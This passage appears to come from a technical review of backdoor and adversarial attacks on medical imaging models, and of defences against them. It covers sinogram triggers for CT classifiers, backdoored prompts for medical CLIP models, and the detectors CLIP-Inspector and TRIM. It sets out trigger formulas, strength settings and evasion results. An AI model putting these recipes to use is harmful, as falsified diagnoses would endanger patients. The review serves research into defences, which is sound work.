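Multiplying the heat map by the diagnosis map, entry by entry, gives a personal trigger for that scan. The attacker adds up the personal triggers, multiplies the sum by a strength factor $\alpha$ and adds the result to a patient's sinogram:

$$T_k=H_k\odot G^k_{task},\qquad T=\sum_k T_k,\qquad \check s=s+\alpha T$$

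Suppose a scan has only four entries, with reconstruction gradients 4, 1, 3 and 2. The median is 2.5. If $a$ is the gradient itself, the heat map is 1.6, 0, 1.2, 0. With diagnosis gradients of 0.5, 2, −1 and 0.2, the personal trigger is 0.8, 0, −1.2, 0. The second entry matters most for the diagnosis, but its trigger value is 0 because the heat map is 0 there.

Finally, the attacker trains the classifier on poisoned data that contains the trigger, which is now fixed. BAPLe updates its noise about 900 times while the prompt adapts. LTGM instead adds up the gradients of one warmed-up network and effectively takes a single very large step, with $\alpha$ set to a million. Its trigger is therefore learned only in a weak sense, and most of the adaptation happens when the classifier learns to respond to the pattern. LTGM also has no perturbation budget, since $\alpha$ scales the whole pattern without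 capping any single change.

### Where the equations and the text disagree

The sum above follows the written description. Equation 7 as printed adds up the heat maps $H_k$ instead, which contain no information about the diagnosis, so it is probably a misprint. If $a$ is the gradient itself and the medians are positive, every surviving heat-map entry is at least 1, and a million times their sum would be far larger than the values in any sinogram. The diagnosis gradients would need a large multiplier, because they should be tiny after the warm-up, when the classifier is almost always right and has very little loss.

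Yang and colleagues also never define $a$. Their equations take both gradients with respect to the reconstructed image, so the maps would have the shape of an image, not a sinogram. The diagnosis equation leaves out the classifier. Their overall objective pushes the prediction away from the true label but doesn't include a target class.

It is also odd that the heat map keeps the entries with the largest reconstruction gradients, since a trigger meant to protect the image should presumably avoid the places where changes damage it most. Perhaps extra noise is less conspicuous where the error is already large, but Yang and colleagues don't make this argument.

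One conference reviewer thought the submission lacked the information needed to reproduce the method, while another called it easily reproducible. In their reply, Yang and colleagues promised a step-by-step algorithm for the final version, but the published paper doesn't contain one.

### Image quality and attack success

The experiments used low-dose CT scans of 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without, from an imaging centre in Iran. Yang and colleagues credit the data to *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (Afshar, Rafiee and colleagues, 2022). Filtered back-projection produced the images, and VGG, a standard image network, classified them.

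They compared LTGM with a BadNets patch and with FIBA, Feng and colleagues' attack, which blends in low-frequency amplitudes from another image. They took FIBA's amplitudes from either a reconstructed image or measured data.

| Trigger in the sinogram | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (clean training) | 99.83% | – | – | – |
| BadNets patch | 99.54% | 98.13% | 16.17 | 0.618 |
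| FIBA, amplitudes from an image | 99.30% | 99.61% | 37.86 | 0.958 |
| FIBA, amplitudes from measured data | 99.67% | 92.08% | 34.05 | 0.977 |
| LTGM without the heat map | 99.76% | 100.00% | 5.31 | 0.047 |
| LTGM | 99.18% | 98.38% | 42.00 | 0.979 |

FIBA with amplitudes from an image had a higher success rate than LTGM, at 99.61%, but LTGM's advantage is image quality. Its PSNR of 42 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8% of the image's brightness range, compared with about 16% for the BadNets patch.

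Without the heat map, the attack worked every time but badly degraded the scan. The PSNR was 5.31, which means a typical error of about 54% of the brightness range, almost 70 times the error with the heat map. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that including the reconstruction gradient preserves image quality. However, removing the lower half of the entries is unlikely to account for so large a difference, so the two triggers probably also differed in overall strength. A fairer test would have scaled them to the same strength before comparing their success rates.

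### How strong the trigger needs to be

Yang and colleagues also varied $\alpha$:

| Strength $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | PSNR | SSIM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 99.48% | 2.70% | 43.74 | 0.988 |
| 300,000 | 98.36% | 97.86% | 43.56 | 0.987 |
| 500,000 | 98.62% | 98.64% | 43.24 | 0.986 |
| 700,000 | 98.93% | 98.64% | 42.80 | 0.984 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.18% | 98.38% | 42.00 | 0.979 |

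The attack almost always failed at a trigger strength of 100,000 and almost always succeeded at 300,000. The threshold must lie between the two, but Yang and colleagues tested no values there. Above 300,000, a stronger trigger barely raised the success rate.

They recommend a strength of one million as the best balance between image quality and attack success. Yet half that strength did slightly better on both measures, with 98.64% success and a PSNR of 43.24. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 98.62% compared with 99.18%. They report no repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Still, clean accuracy rose steadily from 300,000 upwards, perhaps because a stronger trigger is easier for the classifier to distinguish from ordinary noise. Clean accuracy also rose with the noise budget in BadCLIP.

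The 2.70% also suggests that Yang and colleagues excluded images already in the target class, since otherwise even a useless trigger would have had a far higher success rate. This makes their success rates easier to trust than some of those in the BAPLe paper.

The trigger is probably fainter than the reported PSNR makes it seem. Because the reconstruction is linear, a tenfold increase in $\alpha$ should multiply the trigger's squared error by 100, which would lower the PSNR by 20 decibels if the trigger caused all the error. The reported PSNR fell by only 1.74 decibels. Most of the error must therefore have been there without the trigger, presumably because Yang and colleagues compared the triggered scans with the original images and not with clean reconstructions.

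The reported PSNRs closely match a model in which the squared error is a constant plus a term proportional to $\alpha^2$. Fitted to only the weakest and strongest triggers, the model predicts PSNRs of 43.57, 43.25 and 42.81 for the three in between, each within 0.01 of the reported value. By this estimate, the trigger causes only a third of the squared error at the recommended strength. Without the constant error, the PSNR would be about 47 at that strength and 57 at a strength of 300,000. If FIBA's figure of 37.86 includes the same constant error, FIBA's trigger adds nearly six times as much squared error as LTGM's.

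### One data set, one classifier, one reconstruction method

Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and the rest to testing. A CT scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look alike. If a patient has 50 slices, the chance that they are all assigned to the same set is about 1 in 70,000, so almost every patient would appear in both sets. The classifier could then do well partly by recognising patients. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study with 30,000 CT images, avoids this leak by keeping related images together when splitting the data.

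The leak probably inflates clean accuracy more than attack success, since the trigger is the same for every patient. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The study fitted one shared pattern of sinogram noise to 100 chest scans so that it would damage the reconstructed images as much as possible. With the noise capped at 2.5% of the sinogram's range, filtered back-projection gave an average PSNR of 15.7 on those scans and 16.2 on 100 new ones, so the pattern didn't depend much on the particular patients.

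The choice of reconstruction method could matter more. When Gandikota and colleagues fitted noise to each scan, with a cap of 1%, the PSNR fell from 30.4 to 25.2 for filtered back-projection and from 35.7 to 9.5 for learned primal-dual, a neural method. They designed that noise to degrade the image, unlike LTGM's, so the figures don't apply directly to LTGM. But a trigger that is faint after filtered back-projection may not be faint after neural reconstruction, because the noise no longer simply adds a fixed pattern to the image.

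One reviewer of the LTGM paper asked for tests with another classifier, such as ResNet-18, and another suggested different scan settings. Yang and colleagues promised ResNet results, but the published version doesn't include them. They also don't say whether they used readings from a real scanner or simulated the sinograms from finished images. Simulated raw data can differ from real readings because manufacturers process the readings with their own software.

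### What the attacker has to control

LTGM requires access to the classifier's training as well as the scanner, which is more than an attack on finished images requires. Before the backdoor can be used, someone has to train the classifier on poisoned data, and the attacker needs a warmed-up classifier, its gradients and labelled scans to compute the trigger. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks required access to the classifier, which hospitals usually protect well. They call their own assumption, that the attacker is in the scanner or its data connection, "more relaxed", but it only covers the use of the backdoor.

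An attacker with access only to the scanner might conceivably plant a backdoor if the hospital trains its next classifier on its own scans. The attacker could add the trigger only to scans of healthy patients, which the hospital would correctly label "normal", and hope that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. But the attacker would have to guess who is healthy before anyone had read the scan, and use a substitute classifier to compute the trigger. The classifier would also be less likely to learn the trigger, because it could already predict the label from the healthy lungs. Yang and colleagues did not test this version.

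Gandikota and colleagues show that an attacker inside the scanner could succeed with adversarial examples instead of a backdoor. They computed noise for individual sinograms to change how a classifier judged lung nodules. With the noise capped at 1%, they reversed the classifier's prediction between benign and malignant in all 100 test scans, for each of six reconstruction methods. Nobody had tampered with the classifier, and its developers had trained it to resist such noise. But the attacker needs full knowledge of the reconstruction method and must compute new noise for each scan.

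In the final reviews, two meta-reviewers recommended accepting the LTGM paper, largely because they found the idea of attacking before the image exists interesting. A third recommended rejecting it and asked in what circumstances the work would matter clinically.

### Later work on raw scan data

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no other backdoor with a trigger in raw CT or MRI data. In the closest medical study, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) used adversarial noise to attack two neural networks that reconstruct MRI scans of knees and brains. For each scan, they adjusted faint noise in the raw data over 150 steps until the network drew a short white line in the middle of the image, while trying to leave the rest unchanged.

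Before neural reconstruction, the scans with and without noise were nearly identical, with average PSNRs of at least 50. Afterwards, the averages fell to between 26 and 42. The damage often spread well beyond the line, and in some knee scans the joint seemed to change shape. Buğday and colleagues consider these distortions realistic enough to mislead an expert, but they don't report testing this with radiologists.

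They also tried to detect the tampering by comparing each neural reconstruction with one from an older mathematical method. The PSNR and SSIM between the two were about the same whether or not the raw data contained the noise, so a hospital that has only the tampered data couldn't rely on these scores to detect the tampering.

In LTGM, the reconstruction only carries the trigger to the classifier. If a neural network does the reconstruction, an attacker could plant the backdoor in that network instead. Outside medicine, *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a similar attack on images sent by radio. The receiving network reconstructs pictures normally until the connection has a certain noise level or type of fading, and then produces the attacker's picture instead. The attacker doesn't have to add anything to the signal if those conditions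 arise by themselves. In CT or MRI, a scanner setting could perhaps act as the trigger.

Saberi and colleagues think attackers are unlikely to get noise into MRI reconstruction, because the systems are closed. They study such noise mainly because hardware faults and random measurement noise can also disrupt a neural reconstruction. Their defence simulates new measurements from the reconstructed image, reconstructs those, and checks the result against the original measurements. If the two disagree, it searches for a small correction to the input that makes them consistent.

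This works because the network turns faint noise into large errors in the parts of the data that the scanner skipped to save time. It would probably help little against LTGM, whose trigger goes through filtered back-projection and is not amplified this way. A simpler check would be to forward-project the finished CT image and look for anything in the recorded sinogram that no real object could have produced. But measurement noise might hide a trigger as faint as LTGM's, and the check would miss a pattern that the attacker drew on an image and then forward-projected.

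## BAPLe++ and CLIP-Inspector: transfer between models, repair and detection

A hospital that downloads a prompt may load it into a different model from the one the attacker used. If the hospital becomes suspicious, it may want to repair the prompt instead of throwing it away. In BAPLe++, Khan and colleagues studied both situations. They first reran BAPLe on the same four models and six image collections, with the same noise budget, patch size and stated poison rate.

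### Repeating the attack

The table compares six of the twelve model-dataset pairs in the 2024 paper with the new runs:

| Model and images | Clean accuracy, 2024 | Clean accuracy, repeated | Attack success, 2024 | Attack success, repeated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedCLIP, COVID-X | 80.5% | 81.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 61.0% | 61.0% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 62.0% | 63.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
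| PLIP, Kather | 91.6% | 87.8% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 90.8% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.4% | 81.0% | 91.8% | 90.5% |

Clean accuracy and attack success for the other three X-ray pairs match the original results to the last published digit. Hanif and two of his earlier co-authors also worked on BAPLe++, so the team probably reused the code and the random choices of training images. The matching results therefore show that the method runs as described, but they aren't independent confirmation.

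The weakest result is QuiltNet on DigestPath, where the attack success rate was 82.0%. Hanif and colleagues had reported more than 90% for every pair of model and dataset. Khan and colleagues exclude images from the target class when they calculate the rate, which might explain the drop. With two equally common classes, excluding those images turns 91% into 82%. But it should also have lowered QuiltNet's result on PanNuke to about 84%, and that result was 90.5%. Khan and colleagues don't report variation between runs, so chance may have contributed to both results.

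### Moving a backdoor to another model

An attacker trains a prompt for one particular text encoder. The prompt's vectors are inputs to that encoder, and another encoder may respond to the same numbers quite differently. Khan and colleagues nevertheless copied a prompt $p_s$ and its noise $\delta_s$ from a source model to a receiving model without any further training. They then compared the result with an attack trained on the receiving model itself, with its own prompt $p_r$ and noise $\delta_r$:

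$$\mathrm{CAD}=A_r(p_r)-A_r(p_s),\qquad \mathrm{BAD}=S_r(p_r,\delta_r)-S_r(p_s,\delta_s)$$

$A_r$ is the receiving model's clean accuracy and $S_r$ is its attack success rate. CAD stands for clean accuracy difference and BAD for backdoor accuracy difference. An attack transfers perfectly if both are zero. If the locally trained attack has a clean accuracy of 84% and a success rate of 100%, while the copied attack has 70% and 93%, CAD is 0.14 and BAD is 0.07.

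Attacks copied from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP kept almost all their strength, with a BAD below 0.1, but those copied in the other direction became much weaker. Khan and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry. BioMedCLIP may be easier to attack, since a BadNets patch had already worked well on it but poorly on MedCLIP. BAPLe's visible patch might also have helped. The formula for BAD omits the patch, and the paper doesn't separate its effect from that of the copied noise.

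The attack transferred about equally well in either direction between PLIP and QuiltNet, but the results varied by dataset. It transferred worst on Kather. On DigestPath, BAD was close to zero, so the copied attack succeeded about as often as a local one, but clean accuracy fell substantially.

That combination can occur even if the backdoor did not transfer. Suppose the copied prompt makes the receiving model predict the target class for every image, with or without the trigger. The attack success rate is then 100%, and clean accuracy, averaged over both possible target classes, is 50% however common each class is. BAD would look excellent even though the trigger had no effect.

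A less extreme bias could be almost as misleading. For example, half of 1,000 clean test images might be from the target class, and a copied prompt might classify 600 of the 1,000 correctly. If all 400 mistakes are on images from the other class, the prompt gives 80% of those images the target label before anyone adds the trigger.

To find out, Khan and colleagues could run the copied prompt on clean images from outside the target class and count how many receive the target label. If adding the trigger raises that share from 5% to 90%, the backdoor has transferred, but a rise from 85% to 90% would mean that the prompt is merely biased toward that label. They don't report this share, so their conclusion that backdoored prompts can spread between institutions is better supported for the transfer from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, if clean accuracy held up there, than for DigestPath. A hospital would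 probably reject a prompt that performed badly on its own test images.

### Repairing the prompt with DePLe

Khan and colleagues call their repair method DePLe, short for Defense via Prompt Learning. The hospital needs the suspect prompt, the frozen model and a small set of correctly labelled clean images. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class. The method works as follows:

1. Combine the suspect prompt with each class name, run the results through the text encoder, and keep the class vectors $w'_i$ as a fixed reference, or *anchor*.
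2. Start a new prompt from fresh values and compute its class vectors $w_i$.
3. Use the new prompt to classify the clean images and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Measure how far each new class vector is from the old one.
5. Adjust the new prompt to reduce the classification loss and increase the distance, then repeat from step 3 with updated class vectors.

With $C$ classes, the hospital minimises

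$$L_{\mathrm{ce}}-\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\|w_i-w'_i\|_2^2$$

All the class vectors have length 1, so each squared distance lies between 0 and 4. Without this limit, the method could keep lowering the loss just by pushing the vectors further apart.

The idea is that the attacker placed the old class vectors where triggered images would match the target class, so a new prompt should avoid that arrangement. But distance alone doesn't guarantee a change in the model's answers. Suppose $k$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the old class vectors, and the new ones are

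$$w_i=b\,w'_i+a\,k,\qquad a^2+b^2=1,\quad b>0$$

An image vector $v$ then has the score $v\cdot w_i=b\,(v\cdot w'_i)+a\,(v\cdot k)$. The last term is the same for every class, so the class ranking stays the same for every image, with or without the trigger. With $b=0.5$, the average squared distance is 1 and the backdoor is intact. This solution halves the gaps between scores, so the cross-entropy term discourages it somewhat, and a real prompt may be unable to produce it at all. Still, the evidence for DePLe has to come from experiments.

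### DePLe against blurring and compression

Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four ways of altering an image before it reaches the classifier. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. JPEG compression, here at quality 30, discards fine detail. Feature squeezing removes small variations, here apparently with a 3×3 median filter. Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with others nearby. These methods need no training or labelled images, and they can weaken noise that varies quickly from pixel to pixel. For instance, averaging two neighbouring pixels that have changed by +8 and −8 levels cancels the change.

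The table gives the attack success rate after each defence:

| Model and images | No defence | Blur | JPEG | Feature squeezing | Pixel deflection | DePLe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedCLIP, COVID-X | 99.6% | 59.9% | 55.1% | 52.2% | 63.8% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.5% | 51.8% | 46.0% | 65.7% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1% | 55.6% | 50.3% | 58.7% | 47.6% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-X | 100.0% | 91.4% | 88.4% | 97.3% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
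| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 79.4% | 96.4% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.9% | 42.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2% | 66.2% | 55.5% | 81.9% | 42.6% | 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4% | 86.4% | 74.2% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 46.6% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8% | 88.7% | 87.4% | 93.7% | 99.8% | 36.9% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5% | 54.3% | 45.3% | 77.5% | 46.5% | 66.6% |
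| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5% | 83.3% | 68.7% | 86.5% | 79.5% | 51.6% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0% | 71.1% | 60.2% | 73.6% | 99.1% | 66.4% |

DePLe gave the lowest rate for nine of the twelve pairs. On MedCLIP with COVID-X it nearly eliminated the attack, with a rate of 5.1%. If that collection has two equally common classes, as the earlier results suggest, ordinary mistakes alone would put about 17% of the other class's clean images in the target class. The rate is well below this, so with the repaired prompt the noise may even have pushed images away from the target.

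But the average over all twelve pairs was about 40%, and in four of them the attack still worked more than half the time, too often to consider those prompts repaired. On QuiltNet with Kather, the attack worked 66.6% of the time after DePLe and 54.3% after simple blurring, which reduced clean accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Khan and colleagues did not test the two together, though a hospital could use both.

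Such uneven results are common. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* tested sixteen ways of removing backdoors against eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably with the setting, and most of the newer methods did little better overall than two early ones.

Blurring and compression may have worked poorly partly because of BAPLe's visible patch. The patch should survive a mild blur, and with PLIP on Kather the patch usually worked even without the noise. These defences might therefore work better against noise alone, but Khan and colleagues tested them only against the full trigger.

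Pixel deflection often damaged the images so badly that the classifier became useless. On PLIP with Kather, clean accuracy fell from 87.8% to 25.9%. On QuiltNet with DigestPath, it fell to 49.2% while the attack success rate rose to 99.1%, almost exactly the figures for a prompt that always gives the target class. A backdoored prompt seems able to favour the target class for clean images that look unusual, which makes the missing check in the transfer experiments more important.

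DePLe mostly preserved or improved clean accuracy. It raised accuracy on Kather from 87.8% to 94.3% with PLIP and from 89.3% to 96.2% with QuiltNet. Both results are better than those of the ordinary prompts from 2024. The largest loss was 5.9 percentage points, with BioMedCLIP on RSNA18.

### Does the anchor remove the backdoor?

A hospital with clean labelled images could also discard the suspect prompt and train a new one in the usual way. This would be simpler than DePLe, and the new prompt would contain nothing the attacker trained. Khan and colleagues would have to show that the anchor lowers the attack success rate more than ordinary retraining does to justify using it.

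They trained prompts without the anchor, using only the cross-entropy loss, and found that the gain in clean accuracy disappeared. They conclude that the anchor improves accuracy by spreading the class vectors further apart. But they don't report the attack success rate for these prompts, so the 5.1% rate on COVID-X could come from the anchor or from starting again with clean data. Their main table also marks attack success as undefined for a clean prompt, although they could have measured it by testing that prompt on triggered images. Any remaining success could not come from the old prompt, so this test would help show whether the noise needs a backdoor at all.

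The nearest evidence comes from *CLIP-Inspector*, a study of everyday images by Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026). When they trained BadCLIP-backdoored models further on clean images alone, the attack success rate fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, so clean data doesn't automatically remove a backdoor. But this training started from the backdoored parameters, whereas a hospital that discards its prompt would start from fresh ones, so the experiment can't replace the missing measurement.

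Khan and colleagues also leave attackers who know about DePLe to future work.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A hospital might want to know whether a prompt has a backdoor before repairing it. Trigger inversion is meant to detect backdoors without any triggered images. The defender freezes the model and, for each class, uses gradient descent to look for a pattern that makes the model classify many images as that class. If one class is much easier to reach than the rest, it may be the target of a backdoor.

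Neural Cleanse, which missed both FIBA and LIRA, looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $q$ that replaces the pixels under it:

$$\min_{m,q}\;\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot q),\,c\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term rewards patterns that produce class $c$, and the second rewards small masks. The defender then checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the others. This works well when the attacker's trigger is a black square, because the search can find something close to it.

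Faint noise over the whole image counts as large when size is measured by the total change in brightness. A black square of 3 by 3 pixels on a grey area of level 120 changes the brightness by 1,080 levels in total. Noise that changes each pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale image by 4 levels is harder to see, but its total is 200,704, about 186 times as much. A search that penalises the total change will therefore favour a few strongly altered pixels. It can usually find such a patch for every class, even in a clean model, because nothing caps the change to each pixel.

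Pixel Backdoor, a later method that counts altered pixels, has a similar problem. Jindal and colleagues applied it and Neural Cleanse to BadCLIP models, and the recovered patterns looked nothing like the original faint noise. The average SSIM was 0.77 for Neural Cleanse and 0.63 for Pixel Backdoor, compared with 0.96 for the attacker's trigger.

### How CLIP-Inspector decides

CLIP-Inspector, the detector that Jindal and colleagues built, caps the change to each pixel instead of penalising the total. The defender needs full access to the model's parameters, about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to the task, and a list of possible target classes. For each class $c$, the search starts from random noise and minimises

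$$-\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{j\ne c}s_j(x+\delta)\Big]\qquad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}$$

Here $D$ is the set of unrelated images and $s_j$ is the similarity to class $j$. The bracket is the similarity to class $c$ minus the highest similarity to any other class. If an image scores 0.25 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", the bracket for "cat" is −0.05, and the search looks for noise that makes it positive. Jindal and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, but the noise it recovered from BadCLIP models worked 81% of the time, compared with 91% for this objective.

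After 32 steps, the defender tests the noise on other unrelated images. A backdoored target class should have both a high success rate and a low loss, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to such a pattern. In a BadCLIP model for Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the recovered noise succeeded 95% of the time for the true target and at most 28% for any other class. In a clean model, the highest rate for any class was 34%.

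CLIP-Inspector combines the two measurements by counting how many standard deviations each lies from the average over all classes:

$$S(c)=z_{\text{success}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

It standardises these scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. With 50 classes, this rule alone seems likely to flag too many clean models. If a clean model's scores followed a bell curve, at least one would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. Jindal and colleagues mention elsewhere that they treated a high score as invalid because the recovered noise succeeded less than half the time. If they applied that condition throughout, it probably prevented many false alarms.

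### Detection rates and false alarms

Jindal and colleagues tested 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten image collections. The attacks were BadCLIP, WaNet, a visible blend of random noise, and a faint trigger confined to about 3% of the pixels. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which was no better than guessing.

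The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged every model would score 80%. The false alarm rate is also very uncertain. The detector flagged one of the ten clean models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and one prompt in 100 had a backdoor, a hospital that checked 1,000 prompts would get about 99 false alarms and nine or ten real detections.

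When Jindal and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about CLIP-Inspector and tried to evade it, the attack became less reliable and CLIP-Inspector still detected most of the backdoored models.

The recovered noise can also help repair the model. Jindal and colleagues added it to correctly labelled images and briefly continued training. Averaged over all their attacks, including the evasive one, the success rate fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, and clean accuracy barely changed. The success rate was still 64.6% after training on clean images alone, and 52.7% when random noise was added instead. The gain therefore comes mostly from having found a pattern close to the attacker's. The DePLe experiments lack this kind of comparison.

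### Would CLIP-Inspector work on a medical prompt?

Jindal and colleagues tested their detector on pictures of subjects such as food, pets and aircraft, and on satellite images, but not on medical images. The detector also identified three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, so it doesn't require BadCLIP's image-dependent prompt. In principle a hospital could apply it to a prompt from BAPLe, but would need to change the decision rule.

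The main obstacle is the small number of diagnoses. With $n$ classes, the standardised score cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. This limit is 1 for two classes and reaches 2 only at five. The rule can therefore never flag a classifier for PanNuke or DigestPath, however obvious the backdoor. Kather's nine classes allow a score of up to 2.8. On the satellite collection, which had only ten classes, CLIP-Inspector identified the true target in two of four backdoored models. Jindal and colleagues blame classes that are hard to tell apart, but the small number of classes may also have contributed. A hospital could add unrelated class names to the list for comparison, although nobody in these studies tried it.

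The noise limit might also be too low. With PLIP on Kather, BAPLe's noise needed a budget of 8/255 to work well. A defender could search with this larger budget, but stronger noise makes it easier to fool a clean model, so they would have to set the threshold using tests on clean medical prompts.

### Removing triggers with query access only

A hospital that rents a classifier over the internet can't inspect its parameters. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes a defence called TRIM that needs only the classifier's outputs. TRIM works on each incoming image, so it doesn't have to determine whether the model as a whole has a backdoor.

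TRIM uses a general segmentation model to divide the image into regions and ignores any that cover more than a quarter of it. It then replaces one region at a time with plausible content, either based on the surrounding pixels or produced by an image generator, and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious. After checking the regions, it replaces all the suspicious ones in the original image at once. It also stores the regions it has checked, which saves time when the same trigger appears again.

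On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten classes of larger photographs, the success rate fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. The triggers in these tests were 3 by 3 pixels, apparently even the "blended" one, which covers the whole image in other papers. The hardest case was Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, whose trigger differs between images and which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

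Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test learned noise over the whole image, and TRIM would probably work poorly against it. Replacing a quarter of the image leaves the noise in the other three quarters, which may well be enough to keep the model's answer the same. TRIM might find BAPLe's corner patch, but the noise can usually trigger the backdoor without the patch.

Medical images could be a more serious problem for TRIM. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested only photographs, handwritten digits and traffic signs, where the main object is usually large. TRIM skips large regions to avoid removing that object, but the evidence for a diagnosis can be a small spot on a lung. If TRIM replaced that spot with healthy-looking tissue, the model's answer would change from "nodule" to "normal", and TRIM would remove the nodule as a suspected trigger.

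## Is the learned noise a backdoor trigger or ordinary adversarial noise?

DePLe replaces the prompt because Khan and colleagues assume the backdoor is in the prompt. But in BAPLe and BadCLIP the attacker also trains the noise, through an unaltered image encoder. Gradient descent may have found a pattern that pushes almost any image towards the target class, whichever prompt the hospital uses. The noise would then be a universal adversarial perturbation, and the attacker would have gained little by tampering with the prompt.

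Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, cover both possibilities with one formula:

$$\min_{\delta,\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t)\big]\qquad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\theta\ \text{close to}\ \theta_0$$

Here $t$ is the target class and $\theta_0$ is the untampered model. "Close" means the two models give nearly the same predictions on ordinary images. If the attacker cannot change the model, the best $\delta$ is a universal adversarial perturbation. A backdoor attack changes both the image and the model, so the two kinds of attack differ in degree. For BAPLe and BadCLIP, it would be useful to know how much of the success rate would remain with an untampered prompt.

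### Universal noise against untampered medical classifiers

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, computed such noise for classifiers that they had trained normally. They started with no noise and took the training images in random order. For each image, they computed how the loss for the target class changes with every pixel and moved the noise a small step in the direction that lowers it:

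$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\xi\Big(\delta-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\Pi_\xi$ shrinks the noise whenever it exceeds the size limit $\xi$. The procedure ran for at most 15 rounds. BAPLe's training loop would be much the same without the prompt update.

The study covered seven network designs and three tasks: seven classes of skin lesion, four classes of retinal scan, and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. These are the success rates for Inception V3, one of the seven designs, on test images:

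| Images and target class | Learned universal noise | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skin, melanoma | 94.4% | 12.2% |
| Skin, harmless mole | 93.3% | 65.6% |
| Retina, abnormal blood vessels | 95.9% | 24.8% |
| Retina, normal | 84.1% | 25.7% |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 93.3% | 47.2% |
| Chest X-ray, normal | 96.1% | 52.8% |

The success rates include images that already belong to the target class, which is why the rate is so high for random noise. Half of the 540 test X-rays were normal. Even if all of those count as successes, the learned noise must have made the network label at least 92% of the pneumonia X-rays normal.

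Hirano and colleagues kept the noise faint by limiting its L2 norm to 2% of an average image's for skin and chest images and 6% for retinal scans. This is a typical change of about 3 grey levels per pixel, though single pixels can change by more. With a cap of about 5 levels on every pixel, the success rate for melanoma fell to about 75%. The noise was also less effective against some networks. VGG16 labelled only 40% of the skin images melanoma and 32% of the retinal scans normal, not far above the 25% for random noise.

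An attacker may not need medical images to compute the noise. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that everyday photographs can be used instead when the classifier was first trained on photographs, as many medical classifiers are.

### Newer encoders and vision-language models

Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of their networks, whereas BAPLe keeps its encoders frozen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to BAPLe's in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They passed tissue images through a frozen encoder, UNI2-h, and adjusted one noise pattern to make the vectors of the noisy images as different as possible from those of the originals. Separately, they trained a simple classifier on vectors from clean images. The images covered nine classes of colorectal tissue and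 apparently came from the Kather collection, which Hanif and colleagues used for BAPLe.

The noise cut the classifier's accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also worked on encoders that weren't used to make it, lowering accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. So one pattern can ruin a frozen medical encoder's output even when everything trained on top of it is clean. But Wang and colleagues designed the noise without a target class, and the wrong predictions were spread over many classes. Making a classifier assign one chosen diagnosis to every image is harder, though Hirano and colleagues' results suggest it is often possible.

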